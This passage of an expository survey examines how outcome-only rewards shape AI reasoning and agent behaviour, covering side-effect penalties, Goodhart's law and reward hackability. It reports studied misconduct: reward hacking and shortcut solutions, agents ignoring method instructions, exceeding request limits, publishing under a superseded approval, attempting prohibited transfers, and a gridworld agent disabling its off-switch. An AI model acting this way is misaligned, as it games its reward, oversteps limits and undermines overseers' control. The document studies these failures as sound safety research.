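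On hard problems, solutions that take shortcuts can be correct as often as honest ones. Ren and colleagues' figures imply that Claude Opus 4.7 got the right answer in about 43% of the solutions flagged as hacks and 42% of the rest. An answer-only reward on those problems would reward both kinds at almost the same rate. For GPT-4.1, a much weaker model, the figures are about 7% and 14%, so the same reward would favor solutions without shortcuts.

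Wen and colleagues also examined training runs, using an 8-billion-parameter model to check the reasoning. As they trained Qwen2.5-32B, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose slowly from the first steps onward. After 180 steps, the model got nearly all the easier training questions right, but a substantial fraction of its responses still had flawed reasoning.

The best evidence for Wen and colleagues' view comes from their tests on new problems. Other researchers had found that a model without RLVR can catch up with its trained version if both get enough attempts at each problem, which suggested that training adds no new ability. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. By that standard, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. AIME 2025 came out after the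 base model's training data ended, so memory of the problems can't explain the AIME 2025 result. The advantage was less apparent on easier benchmarks, and the trained model did no better than the original on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the larger model Qwen3-32B to look for invalid steps in correct answers from three models, and it found them in 20% to 40% of those answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

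A constant share of flawed reasoning among correct answers doesn't contradict the theorem. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 60% while 30% of correct answers still rest on flawed reasoning. Correct answers with sound reasoning then rise from 14% to 42% of all responses, and those with flawed reasoning from 6% to 18%, so both triple. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail, and that training could then reinforce biases that happen to yield correct answers. They suggest human feedback as one way to correct this.

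### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

A solution can also be valid on paper without having influenced the answer. The importance score that Yu and colleagues used on their 40 puzzle-like tasks, called *causal importance of reasoning*, measures this influence. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer when it must answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens, the score is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k) \,\|\, \text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big),$$

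where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the model gives its answer a probability of 95% before it writes anything and never wavers, the score is 0. If the probability is 5% for the first half of the reasoning and 95% from then on, the score is about 0.36, using logarithms to base 2.

Their other measure, *sufficiency of reasoning*, is 1 if a second model infers the same answer from the reasoning with and without the question, and 0 otherwise. Both scores fell on many of the puzzles. By the end of training, a Llama model's entire reasoning on one kind of logic puzzle was "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, by contrast, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This difference makes sense if the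 model needed to write out its reasoning to solve the MATH problems but could learn many of the puzzles without it.

Neither score measures soundness. The model that multiplies 17 by 24 with two canceling errors might depend heavily on its written steps, and a reader could follow them to 408, so it could score well on both. A valid proof would score low on causal importance if the model wrote it after settling on its answer.

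### Training and prompting for better reasoning

The simplest remedy is to ask for a proper derivation. Ren and colleagues told models not to use shortcuts and let them say that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the share of solutions flagged as hacks fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but without flagged answers it fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost score had come from hacks. On competition mathematics, a different version of the instructions raised accuracy without flagged answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, which suggests that the models could have derived some of the answers they had been guessing.

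Yu and colleagues tried two changes to training. They tested the first on eight tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both ended near zero. The model learned to imitate reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers removed, and then went through RLVR as usual. With 64 examples of this reasoning, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples.

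Their other change, which needs no examples, adds either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward for a right answer. Rewarding one score generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by repeating the question in its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also measured sufficiency with those restatements removed, and it still improved. The extra reward didn't reliably help on tasks where the model initially got almost no answers right.

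Ding and colleagues' method, FAPO, penalizes flawed reasoning directly. A right answer earns 1 if its reasoning is sound and 0 if a checking model finds an invalid step, and a wrong answer earns −1. Because GRPO compares each response with the group average, whether a score of 0 is reinforced or discouraged can change during training. With 2 sound, 4 flawed and 10 wrong responses, the average is −0.5, so training reinforces the flawed ones. With 8 sound, 4 flawed and 4 wrong, the average is 0.25, and training discourages them. The model can therefore learn from flawed responses early on, when it has few sound ones. In preliminary runs, Ding and colleagues treated flawed responses as wrong, which slowed progress at first but led to higher accuracy on AIME 2024 than ordinary RLVR. FAPO itself reduced the share of flawed responses and improved accuracy. It depends on a good checker, though,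 and many of the models they tried as checkers flagged trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions.

Wang and colleagues trained models to judge pairs of responses, giving a bonus when the model chose the right response and its critique made the same main points as a human critique. Two models trained this way became more accurate than versions trained on the choice alone. Because human critiques are expensive, they also trained another model to predict the bonus where no human critique was available. A judging model might have a good reason that the human critic didn't think of, and it would earn no bonus for that reason.

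Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a grade for the whole solution. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem, meant to accept any valid method. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to grade solutions with these schemes, and its grade became the reward. With the outcome-only reward, at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning, according to Gemini, on 26.7% of AIME 2024 problems (about 8 of 30). With the new reward, this rose to 62.6% (about 19). Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, while harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because fuller working leaves more room for slips. These counts exclude solutions to which Gemini gave full marks.

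The change is smaller in the human labels. Annotators judged the reasoning unsound in 152 of the 403 correct answers from the model trained on outcomes (38%), and in 153 of the 457 from the model trained on marking schemes (33%). The new reward added 53 correct answers with sound reasoning but left the number with unsound reasoning almost unchanged.

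## Side effects and ignored instructions about method

An agent can break things, spend someone's money or open private records on the way to a correct result. These side effects matter even if the result is exactly what the user asked for. An unsound proof, by contrast, does no damage by itself, and someone who needs only the answer can ignore the proof.

### The robot and the vase

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the standard example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot earns a reward for moving a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in its path. Because the reward depends only on where the box ends up, the robot will probably knock over the vase.

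Even a tiny advantage in reward is enough for training to favor a route with side effects. Suppose the direct route breaks the vase and takes 10 steps, while the route around it takes 12. If the training algorithm discounts the reward by 1% per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.904 on the direct route and 0.886 on the detour, so training favors breaking the vase for a gain of 0.018. Without discounting, the two routes earn the same reward, and the robot's choice depends on its existing habits.

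If a robot breaks a vase during its task, a developer who inspected the whole room afterward would find the damage. But some side effects don't change anything the developer could inspect, such as when an agent reads a private file without modifying it. Only a record of the agent's actions would reveal what it did.

Subtracting points for breaking the vase would rule out only one kind of damage, like each patch to the wish about the burning building. The robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer could identify and penalize every possible disruption.

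The list would also need different exceptions for each task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking the vase, but necessary for making an omelette. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, instead calls for a general heuristic against side effects, especially those that are hard to reverse.

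### Penalizing lost options

Krakovna and colleagues describe a general form for such a heuristic. At each step, the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is a *baseline* state for comparison, and $d$ measures how far apart the two are. With a suitable weight $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the few steps saved by walking through the vase but not the large reward for making the omelette.

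Their own measure, *relative reachability*, counts the states that the agent has made harder to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(\rho(s'; x) - \rho(s; x),\, 0\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states, and $\rho(s; x)$ is 1 if the agent is in $x$, smaller if $x is farther away, and 0 if the agent can't get there. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty in both cases.

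*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) measures lost ability to achieve goals instead of lost states. In Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, the designer supplies auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward of type $i$ that the agent could still collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent's new reward is

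$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

In one of their gridworlds, from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a crate blocks the way to a goal square. The shortest route pushes the crate down into a corner, and the agent can't get it out again. A slightly longer route pushes the crate aside, where it can still move. Reaching the goal earns 1 point either way. The table shows how the penalty might differ between the two pushes, using invented values for three auxiliary goals and the experiments' default weight of $\lambda = 0.67$.

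| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Total change | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 80 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the crate into the corner | 60 | 78 | 90 | 72 | 0.161 |
| Push the crate aside | 97 | 81 | 118 | 6 | 0.013 |

The experiments discounted rewards by only 0.4% per step, so two extra steps reduce the final reward by less than 1%, and the longer route easily scores higher overall. In the tests, an ordinary learning agent pushed the crate into the corner and the AUP agent didn't.

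Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, without considering the crate. They used 30 by default, but five were enough. Trapping the crate rules out so many future states that it affects most goals, including random ones.

Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing is therefore the weight $\lambda$, and the net reward is $1 - \lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than 1, the agent never finishes. If it is too small, the agent pushes the crate into the corner again. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

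### Choosing a baseline

Most of the objections concern the baseline against which the penalty measures the agent's effects. Amodei and colleagues had already noted that an agent penalized for any departure from the initial state would resist natural changes and the actions of other people. Krakovna and colleagues built small simulated environments that show this and other problems.

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
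|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it, because eating it would be irreversible. |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of the belt, then puts it back to break, as it would have without the agent. |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The penalty misses damage that comes later, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt. |

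The last of these, the *stepwise inaction* baseline, avoids the first two problems, and the AUP formula above uses it. But it can understate an action's effect, as a test with an off-switch shows. The agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth $1/(1-0.996) = 250$. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The measured difference is 1, although disabling the switch changes the value from almost nothing to 250.

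The solution is to simulate several more steps of inaction after each option before comparing them, which requires a model of how the world will develop. AUP behaved as intended in all five of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds when it had such a model, but disabled the switch when it didn't.

Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline either. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent compared against that crash would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define without knowing the task.

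AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Disabling the off-switch leaves the agent able to achieve more, so a penalty only on losses would allow it. But many improvements that people want also make more things possible. An agent that repaired a broken elevator would be penalized if the repair made the auxiliary goals easier to achieve. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing both gains and losses can impede desirable change more than penalizing losses alone.

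### Larger tests and recent work

In its exact form, relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with a thousand states requires a million comparisons. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) is a more complex test suite built on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die by fixed rules, so a small disturbance can spread far. The paper concluded that both penalties needed more research before they could handle large, changing environments.

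Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Agents trained to preserve their ability to pursue just one random goal completed the tasks and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead. SafeLife is a much harder test than the gridworlds, but it is still a game with a few simple rules.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses the choice of $\lambda$, which AUP fixes in advance. It replaces the $Q$-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ while the system runs, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that give guarantees from a limited number of observations. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The guarantee depends on how well those outcomes are defined, so designers must again do some of the work of listing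 bad effects, although the system no longer needs the list to choose each action.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tested whether a language model would avoid side effects if it saw only its reward. Claude Sonnet played several gridworlds and revised its written strategy between rounds, with no change to its weights. In the side-effects world, it earned a visible reward of 45 but a true score of 35 in the first two rounds, and did only slightly better in the third.

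In the paper's boat-racing game, the true score fell from 20, the best possible, to −10. The visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the model was getting worse at the game rather than trading safety for reward. In another of the worlds, reward-only feedback raised both scores. The side-effects result is less striking, but it is a clearer example of a reward that leaves out damage.

### When the method is part of the request

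Penalties for lost options don't help when the user cares about the method itself. Suppose an auditor asks an assistant to open fifty files one at a time, and it summarizes them all in a single call instead. The assistant has ignored the instruction, but the penalty doesn't apply because it hasn't broken anything or removed any options.

The method often matters because the result may be right by luck. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compares two runs of an agent that answers questions about a code repository. One searches the repository and reads the relevant file, while the other gives the same answer from memory. Both answers are correct, but the second run would have given that answer even if someone had changed the code the day before. The paper also tests seven models on multistep procedures, and every model did worst at keeping its tool calls in the right overall order.

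An agent can break procedural rules and still get a perfect score. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned full marks for the final state of the database and its final message to the customer. In 48 of them (83%), it broke at least one procedural rule. The most common violation, writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, occurred in 128 of 140 Claude runs and often made no difference to the database. Doing sums without the required calculator was much rarer, with 11 instances, but could lead to a wrong charge.

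Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, studied instructions about method directly, in 2,031 sessions. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files and could either open them individually or use a batch tool. Shin measured the percentage of files each model opened individually under four versions of the prompt. With the default version, the percentage was zero in all 60 sessions. The table gives the results for the other three versions.

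| Model | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% |

In all ten of its default sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then used the batch tool. But Shin quotes the default prompt as "check these files", and it is unclear whether those sessions also explicitly told the model to open each file separately. If they didn't, using the batch tool was a reasonable choice. When the prompt explicitly ruled out batch reading, four of the six models opened at least 90% of the files individually. The default sessions are therefore weak evidence that models ignore clear instructions, though GPT-4o and Llama did ignore the explicit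 ban on batch reading almost completely.

When Shin removed the batch tool, compliance rose from 0% to about 75% on average across three models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini went from 0% to 100%, while Llama reached only 24%. The first two could therefore do the job file by file, but this doesn't show that they would choose to if the batch tool were available. Correcting the model once during the session gives better evidence, as it worked in all 30 default sessions where Shin tried it. Making the batch tool give deceptive results had no detectable effect on how often models used it, so they apparently weren't choosing it for its accuracy.

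Compliance also varied with the kind of instruction. When told to find and mask private data before analyzing it, models followed the sequence in only 4% of cases, even though no batch tool offered a shortcut. When told to record a reason for each decision, they complied 97% of the time. Shin attributes this to training that rewards detailed, helpful text, such as a record of reasons, but doesn't reward doing steps in a certain order. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways. A model can write down a reason as part of its answer, whereas masking data takes extra steps before it can start on the answer.

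Other work has found a similar difference between words and actions. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models with and without tools after giving them rules against certain transfers. When it could only write text, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules. With tools, it made or attempted prohibited transfers in 63% of ordinary scenarios and 85% of ambiguous ones.

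### What Theorem 1 proves

Shin argues that the gap between promises and behavior is inevitable when training rewards only what a model writes. Theorem 1 of the paper supposes that the reward $R(y)$ depends only on the text $y$, that the user's benefit $U(b)$ depends on the behavior $b$, and that behavior can vary even when the text is the same. It draws two conclusions. One is that for any policy with the highest possible reward, there is another with the same reward and a greater benefit to the user:

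$$R(\pi^\dagger) = R(\pi^*), \qquad U(\pi^\dagger) > U(\pi^*).$$

The other is that, on average, models promise to follow instructions more often than they follow them:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{VCR} - \text{ACR}] > 0,$$

where VCR is the share of sessions in which the model says it will follow the procedure, and ACR is the share in which its tool calls show that it did.

The claim that a better policy exists is sound if the model can choose its actions separately from its text. Shin's notation makes behavior a function of the text and the environment, which would rule out this choice, but that is easy to fix. The argument closely resembles the earlier proof that expected reward does not depend on the path. If a model sometimes opens the files individually and sometimes uses the batch tool after making the same promise, a policy that always opened them individually would earn the same reward and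 serve the user better.

The three assumptions don't imply that training produces the worse policy. A model could always promise to open the files individually and always do so, but in varying order, for a user who slightly prefers alphabetical order. The reward ignores the order, the behavior varies and the user would benefit from a change, so all three hold. Yet the model keeps every promise, and the gap is zero.

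Shin's proof reaches the opposite conclusion by adding, in its last step, that behavior favors shortcuts because they take less effort. This may often be true, but it is an assumption about training, not a consequence of the reward. If the reward doesn't depend on behavior at all, it doesn't favor a batch call over fifty separate ones. Any such preference must come from something else, such as a length penalty, a step limit or a habit from earlier training.

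The experiments can't fill this gap in the proof, because Shin tested finished models from several developers and didn't control their training. That training may have included rewards for the results of tool use, and the theorem doesn't apply to such rewards. To find out whether the reward causes the behavior, researchers need to train agents themselves.

### Agents trained on results alone

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained small language models on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules about method, such as checking a precondition before acting, not repeating a request that has just been refused, and reading something before changing it. Agents trained only on whether they completed the task learned to complete it but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Agents that were also penalized for each violation succeeded at a high rate with almost no violations, so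 following the rules did not prevent success.

Li and Shi also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on TerminalBench, where agents run real shell commands and can do damage such as deleting files or dropping a database. The outcome-only agents committed 3.71 violations per episode, compared with 0.66 for those trained with the penalty. They also took fewer productive actions, about 4 per episode instead of 13. Both groups had low success rates, 12% and 10%, and the difference was well within the variation between runs.

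This comparison shows that an outcome reward can leave harmful habits in place, but not that it creates them. Li and Shi call their rules *outcome-neutral*, meaning breaking them doesn't affect whether the agent succeeds. If that is strictly true, outcome-only training has no systematic effect on how often the agent breaks them, as with the coding agent that opens irrelevant files. The success rate on TerminalBench was also low, so the reward gave the agents little to learn from, and many of the violations may come from the original model.

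In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) measured the same model before and after training. In one task, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 agent completed computing jobs using its own resources and requests to an external service. The instructions limited the number of requests, but nothing prevented the agent from exceeding the limit. The reward accurately measured how much useful work the agent did.

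| Measure | Before training | After training on work done |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the rules on requests | 27.1% | 75.0% |
| Attempts that broke them and beat the best permitted score | 12.5% | 70.8% |
| Work done with the limit in force | 0.675 | 0.908 |
| Work done with permission for more requests | 0.834 | 0.999 |

Training made the agent better at its job, as the last row shows, but also much more likely to exceed its limit. The agent reached the minimum goal in every attempt before and after training, so it didn't need to break the rules to succeed. When Shen added a penalty for violations to the reward, the agent broke the rules in only 8.3% of attempts.

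The rules in Li and Shi's experiments were neutral, but Shen designed tasks in which the best rule-breaking attempt scored higher than any compliant one, so the reward favored violations. The experiment shows that a model will learn to violate explicit instructions when doing so earns a higher reward, but not how often ordinary training tasks reward violations.

Such tasks can have an effect even when they are uncommon. Shen also trained agents on a mixture in which only a quarter of the tasks rewarded breaking the limit. In the rest, the agent was allowed to make the extra requests. At first, rewarded violations occurred in 18.8% of attempts, compared with 81.3% after the same amount of training when every task rewarded them. With more training on the mixture, the rate rose to 97.9% after 128 updates.

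The agents behaved differently even on new tasks where breaking the rules didn't improve the work. In these tasks, an agent had to prepare something for release and get it approved, but the requirements could change before release. In one case, the owner changed the validation rule and replaced the approval after the agent had finished the work. The agent that had been rewarded in training only for work done still published under the old approval, while the agent trained with the penalty updated its report and got a new approval before publishing. Across 32 such tasks, both agents did all the work correctly, but the agent trained with the penalty followed the rules throughout in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the other agent.

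## When an ignored path becomes a proxy failure

Shen's agents earned more reward by exceeding a limit in their instructions. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the developer wanted, so a precise account needs a second quantity beside the reward. Let $U(z,y)$ be the *true value* of a response with path $z$ and output $y$. Leaving out the task $x$, a policy has an expected reward and an expected value:

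$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(y)], \qquad V = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U(z,y)].$$

A *proxy failure* occurs when training raises $J$ while $V$ levels off or falls. It therefore involves both quantities, whereas under-specification concerns only $J$. This is what AI researchers usually mean by *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. In the popular version, a measure is no longer a good measure once it becomes a target.

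### Wrong outputs, costly paths and new settings

An outcome-only reward can lead to three different failures. The table illustrates them with the problem 17 × 24 = 408.

| Failure | Example | Reward at the time | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker error | The checker accepts any answer containing "408", and the model writes "398, 408 or 418" | High | A stricter check of the same output |
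| Costly path | The model finds 408 by opening a private file | High | A record of the path |
| Failure to transfer | The model has memorized 408 and gets 18 × 23 wrong | High in training, low on the new problem | The same check on new problems |

A correct answer reached by unsound reasoning can belong in either of the last two rows. The reasoning is itself a problem if the user wanted a proof, and it fails to transfer if it gives wrong answers to other problems.

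In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied *goal misgeneralization*, a transfer failure in which an agent in a new environment still acts competently but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with a single reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. In a maze game, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they went for the gem 89% of the time.

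Heading right and heading for the coin earn the same reward in training, so the result follows directly from under-specification. The reward was still correct throughout, because an agent that misses the coin gets nothing, so expected reward falls along with expected value. The result is therefore not a proxy failure in the sense above.

The remedy is therefore more varied training rather than a new reward. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find it anywhere in new levels.

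Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some other goal must correlate with the intended one in training but not afterward. They stress that these conditions aren't sufficient, because the result also depends on which goal is easier for the model to learn.

### When rising reward lowers value

The earlier example of three procedures shows when an ignored path becomes a proxy failure. The model starts by deriving 70% of its answers, recalling 20% and enumerating candidates for 10%. These procedures succeed 30%, 90% and 60% of the time, respectively. Repeatedly selecting right answers moves the model toward recall. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 if derived and 0.5 if found by enumeration, and a wrong answer is worth 0. The table shows two possible values for a correctly recalled answer.

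| Rounds of selection | Expected reward | Expected value if a recalled answer is worth 0.2 | Expected value if it is worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.276 | 0.312 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.252 | 0.324 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.226 | 0.337 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.189 | 0.356 |

If the developer cares only about the answer, every right answer is worth 1 and value equals reward, so there is no proxy failure. If a recalled answer is worth 0.2, value falls by almost a third while reward nearly doubles. But if it is worth 0.4, value rises, even though the developer still much prefers derived answers.

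The relevant comparison is between the values of *attempts*. An attempt to derive the answer is worth 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and an attempt to enumerate it is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. An attempt at recall is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 if a recalled answer is worth 0.2, and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if it is worth 0.4. Recall breaks even with the other two when a recalled answer is worth one third.

The general condition is another application of the Price equation. If procedure $k$ has success rate $s_k$ and its right answers are worth $v_k$, one round of selection changes the expected value by

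$$\Delta V = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s_k,\; s_k v_k)}{J},$$

where the covariance weights each procedure by its current share. With recalled answers worth 0.2, the covariance is −0.0108, and dividing by 0.45 gives the drop of 0.024 in the first round. Value must depend on the path, and the procedures that succeed more often must be worth less per attempt.

The formula also assumes that training changes which procedure the model chooses but not how well it carries out each one. If the model could learn to reproduce its right answers exactly, every attempt would succeed after one round, and value would rise from 0.276 to 0.613 even if recalled answers were worth only 0.2.

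Looking only at right answers can therefore be misleading. The average value of a right answer falls in both columns, from 0.61 to 0.22 in the first and from 0.69 to 0.41 in the second, but only the first is a proxy failure. If a growing share of a model's right answers come from unsound reasoning, that is a reason to check whether overall value has fallen, but it doesn't show that it has.

### Which kind of Goodhart effect this is

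*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimizing a proxy can fail to achieve the goal. *Regressional* Goodhart occurs because the proxy differs from the goal, so selecting for high proxy values also selects for a large difference between the two. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches a range where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. In *adversarial* Goodhart, other agents game the proxy.

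The example involves more than regressional Goodhart, although the reward is an imperfect measure of value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates regressional Goodhart with the case of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates won't be the best players, but they will probably be better than candidates picked at random. Regressional Goodhart in this sense makes the gain smaller than hoped but doesn't turn it into a loss.

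A standard model makes this precise. Write the metric as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy. Suppose both are normally distributed, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that if $a > b$, then for large $m$

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m.$$

If the discrepancy is independent of the goal, $c = 0$. With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, each further point on the metric adds about 0.75 points to the goal. The correlation between metric and goal shrinks toward zero among the highest scores, but the goal keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign* Goodhart.

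The sign of the effect depends on $a + c$, the covariance between goal and metric. Independent noise can't make it negative, because a variance is never negative. In the three-procedure example, let $G$ be the value of an attempt and $\xi$ the rest of the procedure's success rate. Then $a$ is 0.0023 and $c$ is −0.0131, so $a + c$ is −0.0108, the same covariance as before. Value falls because recall, the procedure worth the least per attempt, is also the one whose reward most exceeds its value.

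So calling the example simply regressional is wrong if "regressional" means independent noise. If the term covers any imperfect correlation, the label is correct, but we can't tell from it whether value will rise or fall.

Causal Goodhart is a better fit. Among the original model's responses, reward and value have a correlation of 0.77, since wrong answers are worth nothing. Keeping only the right answers would raise the average value from 0.28 to 0.61. But training raises the success rate by switching procedures, which lowers value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example, in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. The paper treats causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart, so the boundary between the two is partly a matter of definition.

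The example is also partly a case of extremal Goodhart, because a developer who estimated the value of a right answer from the original model would be badly wrong after five rounds. But value starts falling in the first round, when the mix of procedures is still fairly close to the original. Adversarial Goodhart would require the policy to actively manipulate the proxy, and a model can come to rely on recall without representing the grader at all. The late o3 checkpoint that broke promises when it believed the grader would reward a finished task is closer to adversarial Goodhart.

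Rare, very large discrepancies between the metric and the goal can also cause value to fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, metric and goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low. In this case, the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum as the metric rises. These results matter for scores without an upper limit, such as those some reward models produce. A pass-or-fail reward has only two values, so training can't keep selecting for ever larger scores.

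### Rewards that are safe for every policy

Perhaps a developer could choose a reward that leaves out part of what matters but never ranks two policies the wrong way round. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that this is almost impossible. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

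Two rewards are hackable if moving from one policy to another can improve one reward and worsen the other, and unhackable otherwise.

Their main theorem covers any set of policies that includes a small region in which every action probability can vary freely. On such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two non-constant linear functions don't increase in exactly the same direction, some change raises one and lowers the other, and a region that allows changes in every direction includes such a change.

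An outcome-only reward can easily rank two policies in the opposite order from their true value. Suppose one policy derives the right answer 90% of the time and another recalls it 91% of the time. The reward favors recall, 0.91 to 0.90. But if a correct answer is worth 1 when derived and 0.2 when recalled, the recalling policy's value is only about 0.18, compared with 0.90 for the deriving policy. Whenever value depends on the path, a small change in success rates can turn a tie in reward between two policies of unequal value into a conflict. Such conflicts also occur among policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy, because that set also contains a region of the required kind.

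The result changes if only finitely many policies are available. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it, a reward for just the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

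If the robot may act at random, even the two-room reward is hackable. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and never cleans the kitchen earns a reward of 0.6 and is worth 0.6. One that cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen earns 0.5 but is worth 1.5. Language models resemble a robot that acts at random, because they choose tokens with probabilities that training adjusts by small amounts.

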